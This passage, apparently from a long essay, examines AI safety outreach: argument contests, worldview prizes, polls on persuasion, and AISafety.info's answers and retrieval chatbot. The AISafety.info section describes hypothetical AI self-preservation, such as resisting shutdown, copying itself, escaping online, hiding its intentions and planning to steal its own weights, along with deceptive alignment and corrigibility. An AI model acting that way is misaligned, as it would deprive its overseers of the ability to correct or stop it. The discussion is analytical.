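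The organisers published about the top tenth of entries in a spreadsheet, in random order. They had planned to choose 20 to 40 winners, who would have received an average of $500 to $1,000 each. Dividing the money among about 80 winning entries lowered the average to $250, though the shares varied. Choosing more winners gave later writers more material, rewarded more people, and let the organisers avoid the hardest choices.

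A reader asked for the arguments to be ranked by effectiveness, or at least sorted into categories. The Center for AI Safety replied that some were certainly better than others, but that it lacked the data to rank the top 80 accurately and that the best order would depend on the audience and the point being made. It had tried categories but found them of little use because many arguments fit more than one.

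The organisers were honest not to present guesses as a ranking, but they could still have labelled the arguments. An argument can have several labels, as the replies on Muehlhauser's list do, and most entrants had already labelled theirs by audience. A writer with a particular objection to answer had to read through 80 arguments in random order to find out whether any helped. The organisers had wanted a collection of points for other people to develop in their own work, and the spreadsheet suits somebody browsing for ideas. It is much less useful as an objection database, even though it contains replies that would belong in one.

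The first visible use of a winning entry was in the announcement itself, which includes a quotation credited in a footnote to a winning submission. In it, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, recalled that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field regarded artificial general intelligence as "lunatic fringe" and rolled their eyes at it, and that fewer did so every year. The organisers hoped that attitudes to AI safety would change in the same way. But they attributed the earlier change to both better AI and the laboratories' publicity, and a collection of arguments could provide only publicity.

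They also urged anyone who planned to use the arguments with the public to be careful, to know the audience well, and to consider contacting the organisation first. The advice was sensible, but they could hardly enforce it after putting the winning entries in the public domain.

### A bounty for longer explanations

The same announcement opened a second contest with another $20,000, offering up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explainers that drew on several sources and made sense to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or anything on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Most winners would probably take less than half an hour to read or watch. The Center for AI Safety listed subjects it especially wanted, including deception, power-seeking, the use of AI in weapons, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines and can no longer manage without them. It would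 not give prizes to work it believed to be false or misleading.

This format was better suited to the AI risk argument, which has several steps and can't fit into 25 words. One commenter hoped to explain the orthogonality thesis because popular introductions tend to skip it. But entries took much more work, and the reward was less certain. Another commenter estimated that a superb entry could take more than 100 hours, which would come to less than $20 an hour even if it won. A winning one-liner in the first contest could earn $250 for a few minutes' work.

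Someone else asked who the readers would be and where the work would appear, since a news explainer, a think-tank report and an email attachment need different writing. The organisers did not expect to have a publisher ready. They might help place some pieces or put them on their own website, but did not guarantee it. They expected the best pieces to suit either intelligent people who knew nothing about machine learning or researchers in the field. Writers who don't know their audience will find it hard to choose examples or decide which objections to answer.

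The bounty ran from August to the end of December 2022. Its first funding came from a programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. Oliver Zhang, posting as ozhang, told an enquirer that the bounty was continuing with money from a different source, and that he and his colleagues had been awarding prizes throughout and would publish the results in January. Someone later asked in the same thread whether the results were out and got no reply there. LessWrong's index includes the bounty announcement and dozens of later posts, some from 2025, but no list of winners. Some writers were evidently paid, but newcomers have no obvious place to find the explainers the judges liked best.

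### The promised tests

When the organisers announced the first contest, they said they would test the arguments on each audience afterwards and collect feedback. The August announcement describes selection by volunteers, review and fact-checking, but mentions no such tests. The winning arguments are therefore the ones that impressed people willing to help with an AI safety contest. Like the members who gave out stamps on Miles's server, these people could check whether an argument was accurate but could only guess whether it would persuade a sceptic.

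The entrants were guessing too. One told stories because, they said, some politicians they knew had no interest in complicated facts. Another reserved several of Yudkowsky's passages for researchers because they thought policymakers and executives might misunderstand them or become suspicious. These guesses may be right, but a volunteer who shares them will approve an entry for the same reason its author wrote it.

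A proper ranking would have needed a lot of readers. Suppose that one argument convinces 50% of the people who read it and another convinces 55%. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If each reader sees one argument, the number of readers needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

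Testing 80 arguments would take almost 125,000 readings, and testing them on three audiences would take three times as many. Eighty arguments also form 3,160 pairs, so about 158 pairs would appear to differ even if all the arguments were equally good. The organisers were right that they couldn't rank the arguments accurately.

A rough test was feasible, however. An experiment needs only about 90 readers per argument to distinguish one that convinces 50% of readers from one that convinces 70%. Testing the whole list would take about 7,200 readings, or 720 people reading ten arguments each. It might be hard to recruit that many policymakers and executives, but a researcher could have tested the ten most promising arguments with 900 readings. Such a test could have identified an argument that works very well or very badly, and shown whether any of them did better than no argument.

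Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers about risk, had already tried some of the arguments in conversation. In a comment on the contest, the interviewer described asking three questions in order:

- When do you expect general AI, such as a system with the mental abilities to run a company?
- What do you think of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous?
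- What do you think of the argument that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off or limiting them, and that this is dangerous?

After each answer, Gates responded to the researcher's points. The prepared explanations grew as the interviews went on because Gates began to address common comments in advance. A website published in 2023 lets people explore interviews with 97 researchers.

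Interviews are a good way to find out which objections researchers raise, because they don't rely on supporters to predict what sceptics will say. They are less suited to comparing arguments, because the interviewer changed the explanations along the way and everyone heard the questions in the same order. A researcher who agreed with the third may have been persuaded by the discussion of the second. The interviews are even less informative about one-liners, since a researcher could ask what a claim meant and get an answer, but someone reading a slogan can't.

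Message tests on the general public come closer to the contest's format. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a large study in which a British group tested messages designed to raise alarm about AI. According to Ng, the claim that AI will cause human extinction largely failed, messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage resonated better, and messages about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

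Ng is a critic of the AI risk argument, and he credits another critic, the AI Panic blog, with pointing him to the study. He gives no sample size, wording or percentages, so readers can't tell how large the differences were, or whether "failed" means that people disbelieved the message, disliked it, or believed it and did nothing. If the result held up, it would still be awkward for the contest, which asked for arguments about existential risk, because the study suggests that many people respond less to that subject than to others, however well it is phrased. But the contest's three audiences are unusual. A machine learning researcher may respond to a technical argument that would bore most voters, and a policymaker may hear about extinction from an adviser who has an hour to explain it.

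Ng mainly objects to groups that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI. He says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. His example of such a message is environmental harm. He considers data centres very efficient for the work they do, and thinks the public already has a much worse impression of them than the facts justify. If he is right, one of the study's more effective messages would break the contest's rule against misleading arguments. The message might also recruit people to the wrong cause, since a voter who worries about electricity and water may ask for fewer data centres without caring whether the AI systems in them are safe.

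## The dispute over paying for arguments on one side

Ng objects to campaigners who look for whatever message works. A LessWrong member made a similar complaint under the contest announcement in 2022. The moderators call him John, and he is almost certainly the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He called the project "epistemically absolutely awful", meaning a bad way to find out what is true. He objected that the organisers were paying for arguments designed to convince people rather than to be true, offered nothing for arguments that AI risk is no big deal, and wanted one-liners.

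The organisers could answer the first charge, since their rules excluded misleading arguments. One of them replied that they wanted sound arguments that were also effective. But a writer can obey that rule and still choose an argument for its effect on a particular listener. One entrant submitted the same paragraph in two versions. In the first, the entrant argued that corporations are already superhuman intelligences that do what shareholders ask, with results nobody much likes, and that AI will be like that but a thousand times faster. The second replaced corporations with governments and shareholders with voters. Both may be sound, but a speaker would presumably choose between them by guessing the listener's politics.

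The complaint about one-liners is harder to answer, because a slogan leaves out the reasoning a reader would need to check. One commenter gave GPT-3, an early language model, one warning about AI as an example and got back nine more, which the commenter thought were decent. The model could presumably have produced nine reassurances just as easily. Another entrant said it's easy to think of slogans that make AI risk seem ridiculous.

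### Off the front page

Wentworth thought the contest might be worth running despite its faults, and he did not ask anyone to take the post down. He wanted enough "mild stigma" around such projects that people would not start them lightly. He also suspected that the organisers could remove most of the harm with a small change, by rewarding fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion.

Somebody asked how judges would grade that. Persuasion is easy to grade, because judges can ask people how seriously they take AI risk before and after they read an argument. A commenter suggested a multiple-choice version of the Intellectual Turing Test, in which people who have heard an explanation try to answer questions as a person worried about AI would. Listeners can pass without agreeing, so a writer would gain little by exaggerating. Because some people would lose interest before they understood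 that much, the commenter proposed judging the shortest arguments by whether they get people to read further. The test would have addressed Wentworth's first complaint better than fact-checking does, but not his second, since listeners would still learn to imitate only one side.

The moderators moved the announcement from LessWrong's front page to the section for personal blog posts. Front-page posts are supposed to be of broad interest, not tied to recent events, and written to explain, not persuade. The moderators had made exceptions for prizes before, and one admitted to not having thought much about this case. Wentworth conceded that the announcement only asked other people to persuade, but thought the principle obviously applied. When someone asked whether he wanted the contest to get fewer entries, he said no. He thought a rule like this should put bad reasoning at a disadvantage, which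 people could accept if they thought their project was worth it. The move cannot have put many readers off, as the post collected more than 500 comments.

### The case for arguing one side

The contest's defenders argued that its purpose was to tell outsiders what the LessWrong community had concluded after well over a decade of arguing about AI risk, not to settle whether the risk was real. They said nobody accuses a health ministry of bad reasoning when it pays for warnings about smoking without spending the same amount on praise of tobacco. They also said that other movements employ people to write slogans, though usually in private. One commenter added that if catastrophe is close and politicians have to act, a community whose careful explanations have failed so far should try what works for everyone else.

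One of the organisers likewise said that the arguments were for outreach and that the organisers were not trying to host a debate about whether the risk was legitimate. This organiser doubted that good reasoning requires equal numbers on each side, particularly in a community whose opinions lean heavily one way, and worried more about misleading arguments going unchallenged.

The defence is weakest where it appeals to what other movements do. A reader pointed out that this reasoning would justify anything movements commonly do, including driving out dissidents. The same reader thought this contest probably did no real harm and would not call it propaganda, but disliked the attitude behind the defence.

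The smoking comparison is better, but it only works if the conclusion is about as secure as the one about tobacco. The contest's organisers had thanked the FTX Future Fund's grant programme in their announcement. Five months later, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund's interest in AI rested on very difficult judgement calls that others had not scrutinised enough. They thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". A foundation that paid for AI safety work therefore considered the question much less settled than the contest's defenders did.

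### Paying the other side

A commenter proposed giving half the money to compelling arguments against AI safety work. An entry might win by arguing that later, more capable models might help us think about the problem, which would make effort now less valuable, but a demand to deal with present harms such as algorithmic bias would not win. Someone else expected the proposal to impress sceptics, because the organisers could say they had paid people to attack their position and could show the best results.

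Someone replied that paying people to find holes in your position is different from paying for "rhetorically optimised tools for the other side", and that the two halves of the contest might cancel out. A third person answered that they would cancel out only if both sides had equally good arguments, and that the side that was right ought to have better ones.

That answer is persuasive for essays, where a reader can follow the reasoning and see where it fails. It is much less persuasive for one-liners, because a true claim seldom has any advantage over a false one in 25 words. The organisers therefore had some reason not to pay for slogans against their own position, but less reason to exclude opposing paragraphs, which could be any length.

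Another suggestion was to pay for refutations of the entries. This would have helped expose bad arguments, but half the prize money was meant to solve a different problem, which was that the collection as a whole might not be a fair sample of the evidence. Refutations would not have added good arguments that nobody was paid to submit.

An example with invented numbers shows how true arguments can mislead. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and there are seven sound and independent arguments. Three are alarming and each double the odds, while the other four are reassuring and each halve them.

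- After all seven: 1/4 × 2³ × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, or a probability of about 11%.
- After the three alarming ones alone: 1/4 × 2³ = 2, or about 67%.

The selection makes this reader far more worried, although the full evidence should make the reader less worried. The organisers promise to vet every entry, but vetting can't prevent this, because a fact-checker would approve all three alarming arguments. The distortion is small if nearly all the sound arguments are alarming, as many people on LessWrong would say they are.

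A reader who knows how the arguments were selected can partly correct for the selection. For example, a collector looking only for alarming arguments would have found the same three whether or not four reassuring ones existed, so those three are little evidence of how the arguments balance overall. But the winning entries went into the public domain for other writers to use, and a policymaker who reads one in a briefing cannot tell that it came from a contest with a fixed conclusion.

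One organiser was open to accepting arguments for and against, in whatever proportion people sent them. In the published rules, the organisers still asked only for arguments that AI risk is real and important. Even if they had accepted both kinds, the proportions would have reflected what LessWrong and EA Forum members believe, and an outsider would want to check those beliefs.

### A prize for changing the fund's mind

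At the Future Fund, Beckstead and colleagues offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed the fund's estimates about AGI in either direction. They defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or transform the world as much as such AI would. The estimates were Beckstead's own, and he said he would accept a bet on either side at those odds.

| Proposition | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
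|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control over it leads to extinction or something comparably bad | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| People develop AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| People develop AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Anyone who moved an estimate to a threshold would receive $500,000. Moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Measured in odds, the larger prize was easier for a sceptic to win. Starting from an estimate of 15% (odds of about 0.18), a sceptic would have had to divide the odds by 5.7 to reach 3% (about 0.03), while a pessimist would have had to multiply them by 17 to reach 75% (odds of 3).

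Beckstead and colleagues also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it changed no estimate. They named Karnofsky's 2012 essay on the Singularity Institute as a past work that might have qualified. Most earlier collectors had wanted standard answers rather than standard objections.

The fund would judge whether it had been wrong, and it acknowledged in its announcement that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting near-term events, could therefore award prizes that the fund had wrongly withheld. This safeguard was sensible but incomplete, because the panel would read only some of the entries that forum users had upvoted or nominated, so it might never see an essay those users disliked.

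Nobody found out how well the plan would work, because FTX collapsed before the deadline and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest and its sceptical winners

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, took over the idea and accepted work posted since the day of the fund's announcement. Its prizes were much smaller, totaling $225,000 for six essays. It asked for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if people develop AGI by 2070. The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, gave estimates from about 10% to 45% for the first and from about 5% to 50% for the second. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how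 well it clarified the concepts involved.

This also pays for persuasion, so Wentworth's first complaint would apply if the judges were easy to fool. But they knew the subject, had time to read thousands of words, and would waste their own organisation's money if they believed a bad argument. A busy policymaker who sees a slogan has none of these protections.

The judges were still a narrow group. In the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel, because Open Philanthropy's staff have strong and unusual views about AI. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, said he was also worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook, and feared the judges might miss an excellent point from someone who didn't.

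There were 135 entries. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argue that financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argues that human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI can do.
- David Wheaton ($37,500) argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that training along the lines used for GPT-4 is very unlikely to produce a model that only pretends to share its designers' goals.
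- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) estimates the chance of catastrophe from classes of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argues that AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential danger.
- Alex Bates ($25,000) argues that uncertainty about the separate steps of the AI risk argument changes the overall estimate.

Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which he called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

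Some readers took the list as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. One was "really quite upset", because the news seemed to come when the danger was most urgent. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's forum announcement, Schukraft explained that the winners were more sceptical than the judges because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own view. The essays had not changed that view very much. The six essays are therefore also a biased sample, but in the opposite direction from the Center for AI Safety's collection. Anyone who lowers their estimate because all six are reassuring repeats the mistake in the numerical example.

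The results also show that a contest can miss rebuttals if it doesn't pay for them. Halperin and his co-authors argue that people who expect to be very rich or dead within a few decades have less reason to save, which should raise interest rates, but rates had not risen much. One commenter replied that investors might save more to profit from AI, which would push rates down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal when their essay first appeared but never thought of entering it, which he regretted once the essay won. He also complained that the judges had endorsed only some of each winner's points without saying which, so nobody else would know what to do with the essays.

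Bates's essay combined people's estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If three forecasters say 1%, 10% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 20%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 9%. One commenter argued that the essay should have used the ordinary average for its headline figure. Another defended the geometric mean, which has done well in forecasting competitions, and said the real mistake was treating the steps of the argument as independent. Schukraft had warned that the judges didn't agree with everything in the winning essays, but a reader who saw only the list of prizes would not know about that warning or the objections to Bates's essay.

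### Ten arguments with their counterarguments

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, published both sides on one page without holding a contest. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out each argument in numbered steps, followed by counterarguments and, for most of the ten, the names of people who have discussed the argument favourably. One argument is that people dominate other species through superior intelligence and coordination, so a more capable "species" of AI would dominate people. The first counterargument is that people may owe their position to culture, which lets them store and share what they learn. Another is that elephants are far cleverer than beetles and have not obviously dominated them.

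The twenty counterarguments have no replies, so the objector always has the last word, whereas an objection database gives it to the reply. This doesn't guarantee that the objections are good. A reader of the copy on LessWrong found the counterarguments "consistently bad" and thought that Grace and Young had not talked to strong critics. The reader offered better ones: language models already understand human motives quite well, and AI could make treaties easier to keep by acting as a neutral inspector that reports violations and reveals nothing else. But the reader found it hard to judge their strength from inside a community devoted to the opposite case.

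Readers could also vote on whether each argument was compelling. On LessWrong the argument from expert opinion came last, which surprised one member. Another explained that AI experts had mostly dismissed AGI in the past, and that a small change in the question could shift their forecasts by 20 years. The votes also depend on how people interpret the question. One voter on the AI Impacts blog could not tell whether it was about existential risk being possible or being likely, and had often answered no to the second.

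Grace and Young also polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the poll as small and scrappy. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated it, and gave a second estimate. When participants also saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen about one time in eighty. In the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

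Different people took part in each round, so something else may explain part of the change. The rise in the main round is also small enough that chance could produce it fairly easily. Still, Grace and Young's best explanation is that the counterarguments caused the change, and if so, readers' conclusions depended heavily on whether they saw the other side. This supports Wentworth's second complaint and suggests why somebody running a campaign would leave the counterarguments out.

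The poll is less useful for ranking the arguments. Grace and Young included a dummy argument that they presented as a threat to humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did third worst at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of control, such as rapid change or dangerous new technologies, followed by those about AI systems as rivals. The argument from expert opinion did worst with the public too.

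## AISafety.info since 2023: its answers to objections and its chatbot

Stampy's team soft-launched AISafety.info in October 2023 with 280 answers, after two paid writing fellowships. The total has since passed 300, according to AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety*. Growth has been slow for a site that once had hundreds of drafts waiting. A team of specialists and volunteers still maintains the site as a project of Ashgro, an American charity.

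In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated funding appeal, the Stampy's AI Safety Info team wrote that the project was "about to die". The team had cut its usual spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 with a skeleton crew, and sought $40,000 to continue for another three or four months. The appeal had raised $395. The team promised to finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot "that MIRI is happy with". Writing more articles was last on its list of uses for extra money.

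### What a newcomer sees

In March 2026, the front page of AISafety.info opened with the claim that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* includes a copy of that page. Below the opening were two links, "Wait, AI will do what?" and "I need more arguments", followed by four headings: AI is advancing fast, AI may pursue goals, AI can win a conflict against us, and experts are highly concerned. Further down, visitors could ask the chatbot questions or go to advanced sections on forecasts, alignment research and governance.

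All four headings support the AI risk argument, so a doubtful visitor who asks for more arguments gets more arguments for the same conclusion. A visitor with a particular objection has to search for it, ask the chatbot, or come across it in one of the articles.

An outsider who admired the site but found it designed for beginners sorted its questions by subject in *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, which the site also hosts. The objections fall into six groups:

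- Superintelligence is unlikely.
- It won't be a big change.
- It won't be risky, for example because a superintelligence would be wise.
- "Why not just" do something simple, such as turn the AI off or put it in a box?
- "Isn't the real concern" something else?
- A philosophical belief makes the problem irrelevant. This group includes questions from religious readers and from people who expect to merge with the machines.

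This suits a newcomer better than Muehlhauser's order by critic.

Opening the front page with the extinction claim is risky. The EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about extinction more. The survey can't show that the campaigning caused the fall, and the post also mentions that a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians with the catastrophic framing. That success may not carry over to a website, because a visitor who finds the first sentence absurd can leave without asking the questions a parliamentarian could ask in a meeting.

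The opening matches the site's purpose. In the June 2026 version of *What is this site about?*, the editors limit the site to dangers on the scale of human extinction from future AI acting in ways nobody intended. They aim to inform people and do not advocate any particular policy. They also try to represent all the major positions when AI safety researchers disagree. That aim covers disagreements within the field, but many stock objections come from people outside it.

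### "Why can't we just turn it off?"

The objection gets a fair statement in AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off*: an off switch might make an AI safer, because we could use it whenever the AI did something we didn't like. In the version of March 2026, the reply goes as follows:

- People have "off switches" too, in the sense that somebody can kill them, and they defend these switches.
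- They do this partly because they don't want to die, but also because they have other things to do. A parent who cared nothing for their own life would still resist a killer in order to go on protecting their child.
- An AI that pursues goals would have the same practical reason to avoid shutdown. A footnote gives Stuart Russell's line about being unable to fetch coffee when dead.
- If the AI is capable enough, it will succeed. It might copy itself, escape through the internet or hide its intentions.
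- Ideally the AI would be "corrigible", meaning that it works with people's attempts to correct it. Researchers have tried hard to make this possible for goal-directed AI, but it isn't clear how to do so even in simple cases.

The parent is a good example because it separates the practical reason for staying alive from the fear of death, which a machine may not have. The claim that a capable enough AI would succeed is much weaker, because it is true of any task if "enough" means enough to succeed. A sceptic wants to know how capable that is, and why nobody would have switched off a weaker version that tried and failed, but the answer doesn't address either question.

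The editors also concede in a footnote that a calculator is perfectly corrigible and that some modern language models arguably are too. They explain that the difficulty is in making a powerful, goal-directed AI corrigible. Most people who now ask about an off switch have used a chatbot, so they may be thinking of the kind of AI that the footnote exempts.

The suggested reading includes *The Off-Switch Game*, which has a more hopeful result for a simple case. Suppose a machine's goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the owner to decide. If U is the action's value to the owner, acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0. Because the owner will allow the action only if U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. For example, if U has a 60% chance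 of being 10 and a 40% chance of being −10, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain about U, and weakens if the owner makes mistakes. The paper doesn't solve the problem for a machine with an entirely different goal. Still, it shows that people know more about simple cases than the answer suggests.

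Other sceptics reject the idea of a machine so much more capable than people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. It describes a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs. The parent-and-child comparison won't persuade anyone who holds this view, because the disagreement is over how capable the AI will be.

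MIRI has a reply that might suit newcomers. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the strongest AIs run in data centres, and that companies don't like to switch off something that earns them money. It adds that when companies observed AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they explained each case away, for instance by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed. Like the Bitcoin comparison in the 2022 contest, this explains why people might not use an off switch that works. A sceptic could answer that the companies were right about the incompetence, or that a government could order a shutdown. But a newcomer can judge these points about companies and governments without first accepting claims about superintelligence.

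### Hype and present harms

Many critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the American cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that could lead to regulation, those executives asked for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender sees the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

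The April 2025 version of AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* quotes warnings from the heads of AI companies, then briefly answers the objection that they are only trying to "hype up their technology". The editors call this an extraordinary claim, since companies rarely find it useful to say that their own products can cause huge harm. They say the more obvious explanation is that the executives believe their warnings.

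Kayser-Bril and Bender's objection is different. They ask how the warnings benefit the companies, and an executive can sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it. A warning about a future product also does little to hurt sales of the current one. It makes the company's technology sound powerful and gives regulators something distant to worry about.

There may be some truth in the cruder version too. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech* thought it fitted the conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In the commenter's view, Altman stressed the risk of extinction while that brought OpenAI money and support, then played it down once safety became less profitable. The commenter doubted that this was true of most people who warn about AI. Someone who replied largely agreed, but added that AI companies certainly no longer need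 doomsday fears to attract investors.

AISafety.info's editors make a stronger case when they cite people with less commercial interest in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk. Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The editors also name two prominent scientists who disagree, LeCun and Ng. They could have added that the worry is older than the companies, since Sotala published his list before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The simplest reply, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is that executives' motives don't affect how smart machines would behave. That is correct even if Kayser-Bril is right about the industry.

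Critics such as Bender combine the charge of hype with a concern about present harms. AISafety.info addresses that concern on a separate page, *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?* In the October 2024 version, the editors agree that bias is a real problem and give examples, including wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors and lower credit limits for women with good credit scores. They quote Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. They add that humanity can deal with both kinds of problem if it decides to.

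Bengio's comparison works for someone who already thinks both dangers are real. But Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely and dependent on dubious assumptions, and gives priority to preventing known kinds of suffering. Someone with this view considers future sea-level rise well established but not the danger from a rogue AI, so the comparison relies on a premise they dispute. AISafety.info's editors end by saying that they concentrate on extinction because they perceive the danger as imminent and most important, but the page gives no reason for this perception.

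AISafety.info's editors have become less combative about misuse. An older answer, to the question *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, was that misuse is not the only risk. By May 2026 the title had changed to *What about people misusing AI?*, which doesn't set misuse against other concerns, and the answer's conclusion was that we have to both prevent misuse and solve alignment.

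### How the chatbot writes an answer

The chatbot began as a way to deal with objections. In 2023 a LessWrong member's post, *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* (the "bingo" being newcomers' common mistakes about alignment), offered $5,000 for a chatbot. Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee responded with a prototype, described in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*. By April, the slides for *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) listed the bounty alongside Stampy's existing bot and website. The Stampy team later based its own version on the prototype.

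The method is called retrieval-augmented generation. markov (2023), in *AI Safety Chatbot*, explains the steps:

1. Software copies articles, papers and blog posts into a database, along with details such as each one's author and link.
2. It cuts the texts into passages of a fixed size and stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When somebody asks a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and finds the passages that are closest to it.
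4. It sends these passages to a language model, with instructions on how to arrange the answer and cite the sources.
5. The model writes a summary with links to the originals.

Visitors could choose among three levels of difficulty. The software used the same passages for each level and changed only the instructions to the model. Visitors who rested the pointer on a technical term saw a one-sentence definition written by a person.

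In 2023 the chatbot always generated the first reply and then suggested follow-up questions that had human-written answers. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it now gives a human-written answer if there is one and otherwise generates a reply. This change is sensible because people have already answered the common objections with some care.

For everything else, the reply can only be as broad as the collection it draws on. StampyAI's *Alignment Research Dataset* includes video channels, "selected posts" from LessWrong, and individual documents that the team picked. Anyone can suggest a source. In *AI Safety Chatbot*, the team says it cared more about quality than quantity, but people who work on AI safety decided what counted as quality.

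Suppose, for illustration, that critics of the AI risk argument wrote 5% of the passages on some question, and that the search picks five passages regardless of which side they take. The chance that none comes from a critic is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even a perfectly accurate summary of the five passages would therefore usually leave the critics out, and a reader who saw five links might assume that they covered the range of opinion.

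Cutting texts into fixed lengths can also separate an objection from its rebuttal. Yudkowsky's reply about instrumental goals, for example, begins with the objection he goes on to reject. A passage that ended there would carry his name but state the opposite of his view, and the model would have to detect this without the rest of the page.

The team warns that the chatbot "will sometimes hallucinate/confabulate/make stuff up", and on the front page it told visitors always to verify the chatbot's sources. The links make this possible, which is an advantage over a chatbot without any. But a linked document may not support the chatbot's summary, so a newcomer still has to compare the two, even when the document is a technical paper.

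### What visitors asked it

A team member watched every available screen recording of people using the chatbot from early June to the beginning of August 2024, and wrote up the results in *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*. Much of the early use came from the developers themselves. Many visitors scrolled briefly and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer asked a second question, and those who did almost always picked a suggested one. The reviewer concluded that most people had "a very casual level of interest".

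A small number of outsiders asked sincere questions of their own. One asked why a superintelligent AI desperate to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective to something easier. This is a good objection, and the stock answer is that an AI would judge the change by its present goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The chatbot's replies to such questions all seemed satisfactory to the reviewer.

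That is one sympathetic person's opinion, and nobody asked the visitors for theirs. The recordings also show some failures. One visitor asked whether AI would kill everyone and got an error message. Another asked why people assume that future AI will be much smarter than humans and still had no answer several minutes later. These are among the most basic questions a newcomer might ask. The reviewer assumed that both faults were minor and temporary, which may be right, but the visitors couldn't have known that.

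When someone typed "What is instrumental convergence?", the chatbot generated a reply even though a human-written one existed. The reviewer proposed matching questions by meaning to prevent this, and the site's current description suggests that the team has at least adopted that aim. Other people used the chatbot in Spanish and Chinese, apparently with success. Volunteers would have needed years to translate 300 articles, so answering in other languages may be the chatbot's most useful contribution.

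### How quickly the answers age

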